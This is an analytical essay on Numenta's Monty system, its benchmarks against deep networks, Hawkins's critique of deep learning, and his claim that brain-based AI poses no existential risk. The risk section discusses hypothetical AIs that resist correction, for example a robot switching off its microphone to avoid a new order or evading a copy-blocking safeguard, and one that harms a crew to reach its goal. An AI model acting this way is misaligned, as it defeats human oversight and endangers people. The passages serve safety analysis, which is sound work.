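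These scores are not comparable with Monty's. BOP uses real scenes with several objects, which makes the task harder, but it also supplies a list of the objects to look for and their 3D models, which makes it easier. FoundationPose does show that a deep network can estimate the pose of a new rigid object without retraining if it is given a 3D model. A useful test would give FoundationPose the models that Monty builds and compare the two systems on the same images.

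Leadholm and colleagues say they did not aim to show that Monty is better than all other learning systems. They also point out that keeping Monty's sensor in one place unnaturally handicaps a system designed to move.

### One object after another

To test forgetting, the researchers taught Monty and the pre-trained transformer the 77 objects one at a time, testing them after each one on all the objects learned so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly as it learned more objects that resembled one another. The transformer suffered catastrophic forgetting.

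The test was about as hard as possible for an ordinary network. While the transformer trained on the fortieth object, every image had the same label, so it could reduce its errors by giving that label to everything. Leadholm and colleagues defend this arrangement by noting that an animal learning which fruits are edible doesn't usually meet them all at once. That is a good reason to want a system that can learn this way, but a common remedy, replaying some old examples alongside the new ones, would have taken few resources here because the whole training set had only 1,078 images.

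An even simpler alternative would leave the pre-trained network unchanged, store its description of each training image, and name a new object by finding the closest stored description. Like Monty, it would add entries without overwriting any. Monty avoids forgetting largely because it stores each object separately, under a name the researchers supply.

Leadholm and colleagues anticipated the objection that Monty's memory grows with each object. They reply that an earlier system based on reference frames resisted forgetting with a fixed capacity, and that Monty stores only about 4 million numbers after learning all 77 objects, compared with 86 million for the transformer. The second point shows that Monty's models are compact, but a small store of labelled examples would also resist forgetting.

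### Counting the operations

Leadholm and colleagues estimate that Monty needed 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to learn the objects than the pre-trained transformer. For the transformer trained from scratch, the paper prints the ratio as "34,0000". The right figure is 34,000, as the researchers' own method shows. They assumed that each image costs the same amount of computation every time a network trains on it, so the ratios depend on the number of images processed:

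- Pre-training: 14 million images × 90 passes = 1.26 billion
- Training from scratch: 1,078 images × 75 passes = 80,850

The first number is about 15,600 times the second, and 528 million divided by 15,600 is about 34,000.

Nearly all of the larger ratio comes from pre-training, which somebody did once and which taught the network to sort photographs into more than 21,000 categories. Anyone who downloads that network needs to run only the further training, which took 25 passes through the 1,078 images. Even counting that stage alone, Monty needed about 11,300 times fewer operations. Dividing the pre-training among 10,000 users and adding one user's share would raise the ratio to about 64,000.

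However, any system that mostly stores what it senses can learn with little computation. Saving a photograph takes almost no arithmetic, and the system does the work later, when it searches its records. The computation needed for recognition is therefore a better test. Leadholm and colleagues found that Monty was more accurate than the transformers for a given number of operations during recognition, and that its advantage grew when it could move around the object.

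That advantage may not hold for a larger collection. The computation Monty needs to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, as the researchers acknowledge, while a transformer that learns more objects needs only a larger final layer. With 7,700 objects instead of 77, Monty would start with about 100 times as many hypotheses. In the Thousand Brains Project's benchmark, with the finger-like sensor and learned rotations, each recognition took about 21 seconds when Monty knew ten distinct objects and 104 seconds when it knew all 77. With the larger set, Monty needed twice as many steps and had more hypotheses to update at each step. The team plans to address this by merging models and reusing their parts, but it is still developing the abilities this requires.

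### Crowded scenes and missing labels

An early reader of the project's plans objected that Monty's design skips the step of working out that some part of what it senses is a separate thing, which a system has to do before it can learn what a cup is. The paper's tests avoid this problem because each object in them floats alone.

The Thousand Brains Project has run a limited test with other objects placed beside the target. Monty identified 73.6 per cent of the targets, compared with 99.3 per cent when the same ten objects appeared alone. The sensor always started on the target, so Monty only had to stay on it. In March 2026 the Thousand Brains Project presented "burst sampling" as a way to deal with several objects. It adds groups of new hypotheses during recognition, which should help when the sensor slips from one object to another.

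The project's benchmark also includes a small trial of learning without labels, in which Monty repeatedly encountered ten distinct objects. In the first round, when every object was new, Monty correctly treated them as new 70 per cent of the time. In later rounds it recognised them 83 per cent of the time.

With ten similar objects, Monty got 40 per cent right in the first round and 87 per cent later. The Thousand Brains Project itself explains that the later score is misleading, because Monty had merged objects into shared models. Each model covered 2.6 objects on average and counted as correct for any of them. Monty would have scored 100 per cent by merging all ten into one model.

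### Photographs, a LEGO robot and ultrasound

For its first real-world test, the team scanned 12 real objects to make 3D models, and Monty learned these in the simulator. The team then photographed the objects with an iPad that records depth as well as colour. Monty moved a small patch over each photograph as if it were moving a sensor. The Thousand Brains Project reports these results, with 48 photographs in each condition:

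| Photographs | Correct | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35 | 73% |
| Dark | 17 | 35% |
| Bright | 21 | 44% |
| Hand covering part of the object | 19 | 40% |
| Second object alongside | 21 | 44% |

Monty scored 80 per cent in a comparable simulated test, and guessing would score 8 per cent. The drop from simulation to ordinary photographs is modest, given that Monty had learned from scans and saw only one side of each object. But it reached a confident answer on only about one in six of those photographs and gave its best guess on the rest. Monty's poor results in dark and bright light are surprising for a system that relies mainly on shape. Either the lighting spoiled the depth readings or colour matters more than the simulated tests suggest. The team found depth faults in about five of the 240 photographs, too few to explain the drop. The team did not test another system on the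 same photographs.

Monty first moved its own sensors in the real world in May 2025, at an internal competition described in the Thousand Brains Project's *Robot Hackathon Presentations and Results* (2025). Tristan Slominski and Ramy Mounir won with a LEGO robot. Monty moved the robot's sensors up and down a tower while turning the object on a platform. The project praised the robot's "outstanding success rate" but did not give a figure. Another team used a small drone with a camera.

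Turning the object was mechanically simpler than moving the whole robot around it. A moving robot would also have to track its own position, and the Thousand Brains Project's *Using Monty for Robotics* recommends external trackers for this where the setting allows. It also explains that Monty depends on software that won't run on the small computers in many hobby robots, so Monty ran on a nearby laptop and exchanged data with the LEGO robot over Wi-Fi. It is still an open question whether the communication delay would matter for a faster robot.

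Clay, Leadholm and a colleague worked on ultrasound, which fits the Gates Foundation's interest in affordable health care. A person moved a handheld probe over a clear bag of fluid with objects inside, while a tracker recorded the probe's position. The team designed Monty to suggest where to move the probe next. The Thousand Brains Project's *ultrasound perception* shows a real object next to the model of it that Monty learned from ultrasound data. This is evidence that Monty can build a model from such data, but the project has not reported how reliably it recognises objects, and a bag of fluid is much simpler than a patient. Most of the code dates from the hackathon and needs an old version of Monty. In *Improve Monty's Performance on Ultrasound*, the project asks outsiders to help.

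### Plans and progress in 2026

Leadholm and colleagues list important abilities that they had not yet studied in Monty, including modelling objects made of other objects, modelling objects that move, and taking actions that change the world. The project has made some progress on all three, though mostly in prototypes and theory.

The Thousand Brains Project's *2025 Q3 Review* (2025) already listed objects made of other objects as a priority. The team has since built a first test set of objects with logos on their surfaces. According to the project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects*, a harder set for testing whole scenes is still to come. For objects that move, the goal for the last quarter of 2025 was theoretical progress on how to use models of their behaviour.

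In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for 2026: to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities. In the project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (April 2026), Clay reported that the platform had advanced most in the first three months. The team had merged 197 sets of changes into the main code, simplified how users configure experiments, and made major progress in separating the motor system from the simulator.

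It also had a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a simulator that calculates forces and contact between objects. Monty can't learn to push a cup or open a drawer unless objects respond to its touch.

The new capabilities were less mature. Burst sampling was in the main code. The team had finished a research prototype of a sensor module for flat features such as printed patterns, and was still debugging and improving the way Monty models objects made of parts. Clay's outline of the quarter does not mention the Solutions Incubator she had announced in January, but it lists a community strategy for the year.

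In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025 Review / 2026 Direction & Goals* (2026), Clay noted that people outside the project were starting to use Monty. One of them, an undergraduate, discussed plans for a final-year robot project in the forum thread *Design of Final-Year Undergraduate Project with the Inclusion of the TBP!*. The student first considered mounting a camera on the robot's gripper, but chose a fixed stereo camera and simulated its movement, as the project's team had done with iPad photographs.

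## Is Hawkins right that deep learning is not a path to real intelligence?

Hawkins is right about some of deep learning's limits, but results from 2025 and 2026 have weakened much of his argument. The networks in general use still don't keep learning after their training ends, and they need far more data and energy than a brain. However, deep networks now control robots and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and some form orderly models of what they deal with. His broadest claim, that no such system can be truly intelligent, can't be tested as he states it.

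In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins wrote that an intelligent machine would have to learn continuously, learn by moving, build many models of each thing and store its knowledge in reference frames. In a late 2024 essay in Fast Company Middle East, *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain's sensorimotor principles*, he went further and wrote that "we cannot create truly intelligent AI using deep learning." Leadholm and other colleagues of his similarly wrote in the February 2026 revision of their paper on Monty that current AI lacks rapid, continual learning, grounding in movement and sensation, and structured knowledge.

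The argument contains five claims:

1. Deep networks do not learn continuously.
2. They need too much data and energy.
3. They learn without moving or acting.
4. They have no structured model of the world.
5. Making them bigger will therefore not produce general intelligence.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Several of these claims can be checked against ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best of the leading AI systems scored about 0.5 per cent.

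The score rewards players who need few actions. *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI agents that explore unknown environments, gives the formula for one game:

score = Σ *l* × min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²) / Σ *l*

Here *l* is the level number, *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline, and *a* is the number the player takes. The top sum covers only completed levels, and a separate cap stops very fast play from making up for unfinished ones. In a six-level game, the level numbers add up to 21. A player who finishes the first four levels with twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, which is 2.5 out of 21, or 12 per cent. At the baseline pace, the same four levels earn 48 per cent.

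In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one is the same for every company. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. Even on the standard harness, the six-month gain was very large.

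### Continuous learning

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, Hawkins wrote that people can learn something new from a few glances or touches without forgetting what they already know. Engineers normally finish training a deep network before putting it to use.

Current models partly get round this by keeping notes. On the standard harness, Astra chose which notes to carry forward through a game. OpenAI's features also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. These features mattered more than how long Astra reasoned. It scored 96.7 per cent with them and no extra reasoning, against 62.7 per cent without them at maximum reasoning. OpenAI had already found in July that they tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Some of the earlier low scores therefore came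 from models losing track of what they had worked out.

But notes do not change the network. Someone who couldn't form new memories could use a careful diary to keep appointments, but would never get better at the piano. Astra likewise finishes a game with the same connection weights it started with, so Hawkins's first claim holds for the systems people use now.

This may not be a limit of deep learning itself. Numenta's own dendrite network is a deep network, and it kept most of what it had learned as it trained on a long series of easy tasks.

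### Data and energy

Astra needed little experience to learn each game. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in this kind of learning.

Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before it played the games, so Hawkins is still right that deep networks need a great deal of data to get started. His claim is much weaker for learning a new task after that, a distinction that also matters in Monty's comparison with vision transformers. Adults also bring decades of experience and whatever evolution built into the brain to a new task, and there is no agreed way to convert that into an amount of training data.

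Hawkins is plainly right about energy. ARC Prize put the cost of Astra's standard run at $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. It paid its human testers roughly $18 for each game they completed. It also estimated that a brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, but that figure isn't comparable with Astra's cost, because the price of running a model also covers chips, buildings and profit.

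High energy use doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence, though. In *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, a thread on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, someone asked where Hawkins had said that energy use would keep language models from reaching general intelligence. Nobody replied with such a statement, and the person who asked concluded that Hawkins had probably been objecting to the idea that bigger models would be enough.

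### Moving and acting

Hawkins wrote in a 2024 essay that ChatGPT could not check whether dogs have purple fur, because it knows only what people have written. This was a fair criticism of a chatbot trained on text, but engineers can also connect a deep network to cameras and motors.

Google DeepMind has done this with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it announced in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The model turns images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In two working Mercedes-Benz factories, it controlled a humanoid robot that took metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order the production line needed. Google reported a 96 per cent success rate. This was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long it worked, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Outsiders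 can't easily check the figure because only Google's robotics partners have access to the model (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba*, 2026).

Google trained the system partly on simulations, real demonstrations and 5,000 hours of data on handling objects, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). A child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets that many hours in about 14 months and learns far more than how to handle objects, but 5,000 hours is modest for deep learning.

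Clay and colleagues argued in 2024 against building robots on internet-scale language and media data. Gemini Robotics combines language and vision with data from robots, and the factory result suggests that robots trained this way can do useful work. But the robot did most of its learning before it started work, and it needed weeks of further training for the factory, where a new employee would probably learn to sort the brackets in minutes.

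Hawkins could reply that a network trained on a robot's sensations and movements is a sensorimotor system, so the engineers have adopted his view. He would have a point about the value of movement, but such networks greatly weaken his objection that deep learning is "not designed to interact with the world".

In his essay, Hawkins also argues that deep learning can't discover new knowledge, because no amount of reading would tell ChatGPT whether there is life on Mars. But mathematical proofs don't require new observations, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture about networks of points and lines. A biologist who never left her study couldn't find out whether there is life on Mars either, so the example shows the need for instruments but gives little evidence about how a mind should learn.

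### Models of the world

According to Hawkins, a language model has a model of language but not of the things language describes. Researchers have tested this by looking inside networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of legal moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

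Other networks predict well without a sound model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The next turn it gave was almost always legal, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that don't exist. When they closed 1 per cent of the real streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to give the force on a planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

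Astra's notes from ARC-AGI-3 give another kind of evidence. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Monty's hypotheses also consist largely of a location and an orientation. In a separate trial with a harness that let Astra write programs, it wrote one to model moving patrols in a maze and another to check its predictions against what happened. Hawkins says the brain tests its knowledge in much the same way, by predicting what it will sense after each movement. But a grid game is easy to describe with coordinates, and we can't tell from written notes how the network represents the game internally.

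The claim that deep networks have no structured models is therefore wrong as a general rule, but there is good evidence that they form such models unreliably and can predict well without them. Hawkins would say that reference frames have to be part of the design, which is a reasonable proposal for making these models more reliable.

### Is scale enough?

Hawkins's doubts about scale have some support. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 report that an earlier version of the test remained hard for models despite years of growth in training data and computing power, and that models without a reasoning stage still did badly on it in March 2026. Progress came when companies let models reason at length before answering. Hawkins was right that bigger networks alone were not enough, but the improvement came from within deep learning.

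The designers also argued that reasoning models work only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and can check their answers exactly. Within months, Astra did well on games meant to require almost no outside knowledge, without being told the goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings.

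Hawkins argues that people should judge what an AI system could ever do by how it learns and represents the world, not by its outputs, so no test result could settle his version of the claim. If "truly intelligent" means "works like a brain", deep learning does not qualify, by definition.

Hawkins's one forecast that events could disprove is that brain-based AI will replace deep learning as the central technology, but he gives no date. The same essay says the two will coexist and that deep learning will remain valuable for specific tasks. Clay and colleagues call their own approach "alternative, complementary".

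### Is the cortex the way past the limits?

Even if all five claims were true, it would not follow that engineers should copy the neocortex. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees with much of Hawkins's criticism. In an interview summarised by NYU Courant (2026), he warned that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a "dead end" and called for systems that understand the physical world. But his preferred alternative, an architecture called JEPA, is still a deep network, trained to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel.

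François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, also thinks deep learning has a basic weakness. His textbook, Deep Learning with Python, explains that such models struggle with novelty because they are large curves fitted to data. He wants to combine them with programs that search for explicit rules. LeCun and Chollet both accept that deep learning is missing something, but neither looks for it in cortical columns.

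Some of Hawkins's admirers accept his neuroscience but doubt his approach to engineering AI. The engineer who writes tianpan.co (2026) thinks *On Intelligence* was right about what the brain does and "almost certainly wrong" about how to build a machine to do it. steve.blog (2022) praises the theory of the brain but complains that Hawkins generalises too much from biology when he discusses AI.

Hawkins starts with the brain because it is the only thing everyone agrees is intelligent. Sean's Blog objects that crows, ravens and octopuses are intelligent without cortical columns, and suggests looking for what all clever animals share. The objection is weaker for birds, because Martin Stacho and colleagues reported in 2020 that the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls contain repeating circuits much like those of the cortex. But octopuses show that clever behaviour does not require columns, though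 columns could still be a good way to produce it.

Investors have recently funded a related idea. Wired reported in June 2026 that a start-up called Flourish had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is about 185 times the Gates Foundation's grant for the Thousand Brains Project. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded the company to build AI that uses much less power. It plans to study cortical columns with electron microscopes in its own laboratory and hopes for a breakthrough within five years.

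The money shows that some investors take cortical circuits seriously, but it isn't evidence that the approach works. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) notes that one backer, Lux Capital, employs Reardon as a venture partner. Flourish also plans to find out how columns work before settling on a design, whereas Hawkins believes he already knows the main principles. Flourish's researchers might confirm his theory or find that columns do something else.

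Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on a task that matters to both. A useful trial would give Monty and a robot model such as Google's the same unfamiliar part, the same hour of practice and the same computer, then test whether each could handle it without getting worse at handling the old parts. Monty could not yet do this trial, because it recognises objects but doesn't pick them up.

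## Would brain-based AI be free of existential risk, as Hawkins argues?

Brain-based AI would probably still carry existential risk, meaning a danger that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good. Hawkins makes a good case that a machine modelled on the neocortex would not crave power or fear death by default. But a machine that does useful work must have goals, and he doesn't explain how designers would choose and install goals that stay harmless as the machine becomes more capable.

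### The argument

Hawkins devotes a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* to the existential risks of machine intelligence, but he had made parts of the case before. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) describes an event where he said that AI is not inherently dangerous but the ability to self-replicate is. In 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had voiced alarm about AI, he argued in an essay for the technology site Recode that such fears rest on three mistaken assumptions: that intelligent machines would copy themselves, that they would have human-like desires, and that they would set off an explosion of intelligence.

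Put together, his argument has six premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. In people, the neocortex learns this model, while drives and emotions come from older parts of the brain.
3. Engineers can copy the neocortex without copying those drives.
4. A model without drives wants nothing, so a machine will not seek power or resist being switched off unless its designers build that in.
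5. No machine can explode in ability, because it must gain most of its knowledge by acting in the world, at the world's pace.
6. A machine that did pursue a harmful goal could not gather enough resources to stop people from shutting it down.

Hawkins concludes that intelligent machines pose no existential risk. The fourth premise matters most, because he does not believe that a copy of the neocortex would be enough to make a robot. He accepts that intelligent machines will need some goals, since robots sent to build a base on Mars should not lie in the sun all day, but he claims that people will decide what those goals are.

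Harris (2021) and Hawkins discussed the difference between bad outcomes and existential risk in the podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a newsletter's account of the conversation, Harris argued that people would build machines that think too fast for their makers to follow, leaving countless ways to cause a disaster by accident. Hawkins agreed that there was risk but did not accept that it was existential, because the machines would have only the brain that people gave them.

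He also accepts that people could misuse intelligent machines, as they can any powerful tool. He worries separately about self-replication, because a virus can kill millions without any intelligence. A later chapter of his book covers the existential risks of human intelligence, such as short-sighted drives and false beliefs.

Hawkins does not seem to have withdrawn the argument since 2021. In *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*, Faggella interviewed him for a series about what kind of intelligence should come after humanity. Hawkins also expresses the hope that machines could carry human knowledge into a future without people in the last part of *A Thousand Brains*. That hope fits badly with his reassurance about risk, because a machine that outlived humanity would have no one to give it orders. It would have to find energy and repair itself, so its designers would have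 to build in something close to a survival drive.

### Can a mind know things and want nothing?

Medical evidence suggests that people can lose motivation without losing knowledge. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the neocortex that help to select actions. Left alone, the patients could spend hours doing nothing, but their intellectual abilities were largely normal and they became much more active when somebody prompted them. This supports the second and fourth premises. A machine in the same condition might know a great deal but do nothing until instructed.

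The patients were also nearly helpless without other people. An owner who wanted a machine to run a warehouse overnight could not prompt it at every step, so engineers would have to give it a substitute for what the patients had lost.

Anatomists object to Hawkins's picture of a new brain laid over an old one. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen argued in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020) that evolution did not add the neocortex on top of a complete reptile brain, because all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions in modified forms. This objection weakens his account of the brain's history more than his argument about risk, which requires only that one part of the brain learns about the world and another supplies the drives.

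Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety with a focus on the brain, agrees with Hawkins about much of the neuroscience but rejects his conclusion about risk. In his *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, he places learning algorithms in regions such as the cortex and evolved reflexes in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks the whole brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world works and uses rewards to choose among possible actions. In his view, innate drives supply the rewards by making pain bad and eating when hungry good, and the brain learns what else to value from there.

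On this view, a copy of only the learning part would still have to learn what to value from something. Engineers could leave out hunger and jealousy, but they would have to replace them with another source of rewards.

Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which has no ambitions of its own but which a general can use to plan an attack and a trader can use to plan a journey. In his own theory, however, the neocortex also helps to direct movement, and a system that moves has to choose among many possible movements. It could follow a harmless rule, such as looking wherever it is most uncertain, but the choice of rule is part of the design, and a map's lack of ambitions doesn't show that the rule is safe.

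### What would replace the older brain?

Hawkins uses the example of an animal looking for food to explain how the two parts work together. Hunger, which comes from an older region, prompts the neocortex to search its model, where it finds two places that had food before. The route to one follows a river, and the route to the other crosses a field where tigers live. The older region associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that steer the animal away from the second route.

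Byrnes accepts this as a starting point and asks what evaluator engineers would put in the older region's place. It can't easily be another intelligent system that understands the world, because that system would need goals of its own and the designers would face the same problem again. If it is a fairly simple program, it has to judge plans it doesn't understand.

The robots on Mars need an oxygen plant to build a base, a gear to build the plant, and a lubricant to make the gear turn. The evaluator can learn to score the lubricant highly, without any information about lubricants, by passing value backwards from the goal. If it scores a finished base at 1 and each earlier step at nine-tenths of the step that follows, the oxygen plant scores 0.9, the gear 0.81 and the lubricant about 0.73. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar, partly in the basal ganglia, and that any machine able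 to work out intermediate steps would need an equivalent.

The method that makes the robots resourceful could also lead them to cause harm. A robot might find that it can get lubricant by draining the brakes of the crew's vehicle, which would get the gear working just as a trip to the storeroom would. Unless the evaluator accounts for the harm to the crew, it scores both plans at 0.73. The designers would add a rule about vehicles, and then they would have to anticipate the next harmful plan.

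Safety researchers distinguish two ways this can fail. In the first, called outer misalignment, the designers write down the wrong goal. Byrnes imagines a company that lets a machine make its business decisions and, for legal reasons, gives the machine the sole goal of raising the share price. The machine could manage the business well for a year or two and then discover that breaking into the stock exchange's computers raises the price faster.

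In the second, inner misalignment, the designers write down the right goal but the values the system learns drift away from it. For example, evolution gave people a sex drive that produced children, but they learned to satisfy it with contraception. Byrnes points out that Hawkins writes approvingly about how the neocortex can thwart the older brain. It is odd that Hawkins hopes people's learned goals will overrule their built-in drives but doesn't worry that a machine's might do the same.

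The problem may still have a solution. Evaluators need not be crude, and one reader of Byrnes's argument suggested using a neural network trained to recognise good and bad plans. Byrnes agreed this was possible but asked how anyone would train it, since the engineers would need examples of obedience and disobedience covering situations nobody had yet seen.

### Why would a machine ignore a second order?

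Hawkins thinks the usual story of a runaway machine, which accepts one request and then refuses when people ask it to stop, is absurd. He asks why anyone would design a machine that obeys the first request and ignores all the others. At a Numenta research meeting about *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that he might pursue something aggressively too, but would agree to stop if asked.

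Russell's best-known example shows how refusal could arise without anyone designing it. A robot has the goal of fetching coffee and ranks plans by the chance that the coffee arrives. It knows there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will change the order to tea while it is on the way. The chance of delivering coffee is 90 per cent with its microphone on and 100 per cent with it off, so the robot switches the microphone off. It would follow the second order if it heard it, but it still evaluates plans by the first order when it decides whether to keep listening.

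The designers could penalise the robot for touching its microphone. With a penalty of 0.5, the plan scores 0.5 instead of 1, and leaving the microphone on is better. But walking out of earshot still scores 1. The penalty works only if it covers every way of avoiding a new order, including ways the designers haven't thought of, and a more capable robot will find more of these.

The same reasoning applies to many other goals. A system can usually achieve its goal better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and has more money, computing power or copies of itself. Researchers call this instrumental convergence and usually credit the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It is the most serious objection to the fourth premise, because the designer builds in only an ordinary goal and the dangerous aims follow from it.

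Most real goals are less single-minded than the robot's. A person who wants coffee also wants to keep her job and avoid injuring anyone, and she gives up easily if the coffee machine is broken. Hawkins can fairly say that a sensible designer would make machines more like her. Byrnes gives three arguments for expecting ruthlessly goal-driven systems anyway, which he calls external competition, internal competition and training, and he considers all three "directionally valid". Competition between developers could favour the machines that pursue results hardest. Goals could also compete inside one system if it can edit its own connections. Someone who could rewire her brain, and felt strongly about animal cruelty for an hour, might use that hour to remove her taste for meat permanently. A machine that made such edits often enough could end up with one goal and nothing to restrain it.

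There is also a promising answer to the coffee problem, though it differs from Hawkins's. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, studied a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks she would welcome with a probability of 80 per cent, which is worth 10, and hate with a probability of 20 per cent, which is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

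0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot waits and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the plan, the bad outcome is worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because her decision gives it information about the plan.

The result depends on the robot trusting her judgement. If it thinks she decides at random, it expects her to approve the plan half the time whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth half of 4, or 2, and the robot does better by acting without her. A robot that is certain about its goal also gains nothing by waiting. So designers may be able to build machines that accept correction, but the machines would need the right kind of uncertainty, and it would have to last as they learned more about people and their mistakes.

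### Which designers?

Hawkins's reply to most of these worries is that people set the goals. This rules out an existential risk only if nearly everyone who ever builds powerful machines chooses goals carefully, installs them correctly and doesn't cut corners. Many would have reason not to. A firm close to bankruptcy might accept a small chance of losing control in exchange for better results, and an army might want a weapon that the enemy can't easily call off. Others might not believe the warnings.

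The Thousand Brains Project can't choose the goals of future versions of Monty either. The code is open source, which helps researchers but means that Hawkins's assurance about designers has to hold for anyone who modifies the code, not just his colleagues.

Hawkins's own book further weakens the assumption that people will reliably give machines good goals, because it argues that short-sighted drives and false beliefs make people a danger to themselves.

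At the meeting about Russell's book, Ahmad disagreed with Hawkins's example, saying that a machine that did whatever any random person asked would be very dangerous. A machine must therefore decide whose orders to follow and which ones to refuse, so its designers can't make it safe just by making it easy to stop.

Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features, which he compares to the system in his car that brakes before a collision even if the driver is pressing the accelerator. That system works well because the car does not try to get around it. But if a machine had a goal that copying its own code would serve, it would have a reason to get past a program that blocked copying, and it might understand the computer well enough to find a way the program did not cover. Such barriers are still worth building, particularly while machines are too weak to get past them.

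### What Monty's goals do

Monty is a useful test of the claim that goals are separate from intelligence, because its programmers separated them. Its learning modules hold the models, and its goal states only move the sensor to where its readings can best distinguish between two hypotheses.

Hawkins is right about Monty in its current form. Its goals last for seconds, it has no model of its programmers or of itself, and it does not change the objects it senses, so it has no reason to resist being switched off.

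But even Monty's knowledge is a map with a purpose. Its designers gave it the fixed aim of identifying the object, and its movements follow from that aim. The aim is harmless because Monty can only look or touch. If it could also push and open things, the most informative action might be to cut open a sealed parcel, so the same aim would need limits that it doesn't need now.

In their 2024 paper, Clay and colleagues plan to make their system act on the world in future work and to add reinforcement learning. They describe the goal at the top of the system only in outline, as "an innate requirement". In a robot that lays a table, higher modules could give lower ones goals such as moving a fork to the left of a plate, but something would have to supply the goal of laying the table. That missing part corresponds to the older regions of the brain in Hawkins's theory. Clay and colleagues are the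 people best placed to show that it can be made safe, but they have not designed it yet.

The planned use of reinforcement learning matters because the Mars robots went wrong through the values they learned. Reinforcement learning would not make Monty dangerous at anything like its present ability. But the Thousand Brains Project hopes its system will also work on the web, where an action may be a purchase or a message.

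Monty's design could help with safety in one respect. Engineers can read its current hypothesis and goal state directly, whereas they have to infer what a deep network is pursuing from its behaviour or internal activity. This advantage might shrink as the system grows. A goal that is just a location is easy to check, but a system with thousands of modules, each with its own models of abstract things, could be very hard to follow. If the modules used sparse patterns of cells, as real columns are supposed to, a person would first have to work out what each pattern stood for.

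### Could its abilities explode?

An intelligence explosion could happen if a machine good at designing AI built a better one, which built a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. Hawkins thinks this idea rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. Engineers can make a machine that thinks faster or has more memory, but it would start out ignorant and still have to learn. A farmer who thought a million times faster would wait just as long to see whether a new kind of wheat survived the winter.

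This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could become all-knowing overnight by thinking, but it is weaker against faster progress in general. Mathematics and programming need few physical experiments. A simulator can run faster than the world, and Monty learned its household objects in one. Machines can also share what they learn in a way that people can't. If 1,000 robots each explored new objects for a day and pooled their models, each would have about 2.7 years of experience. Monty stores every object as a separate list of points, so its knowledge would be particularly easy to copy.

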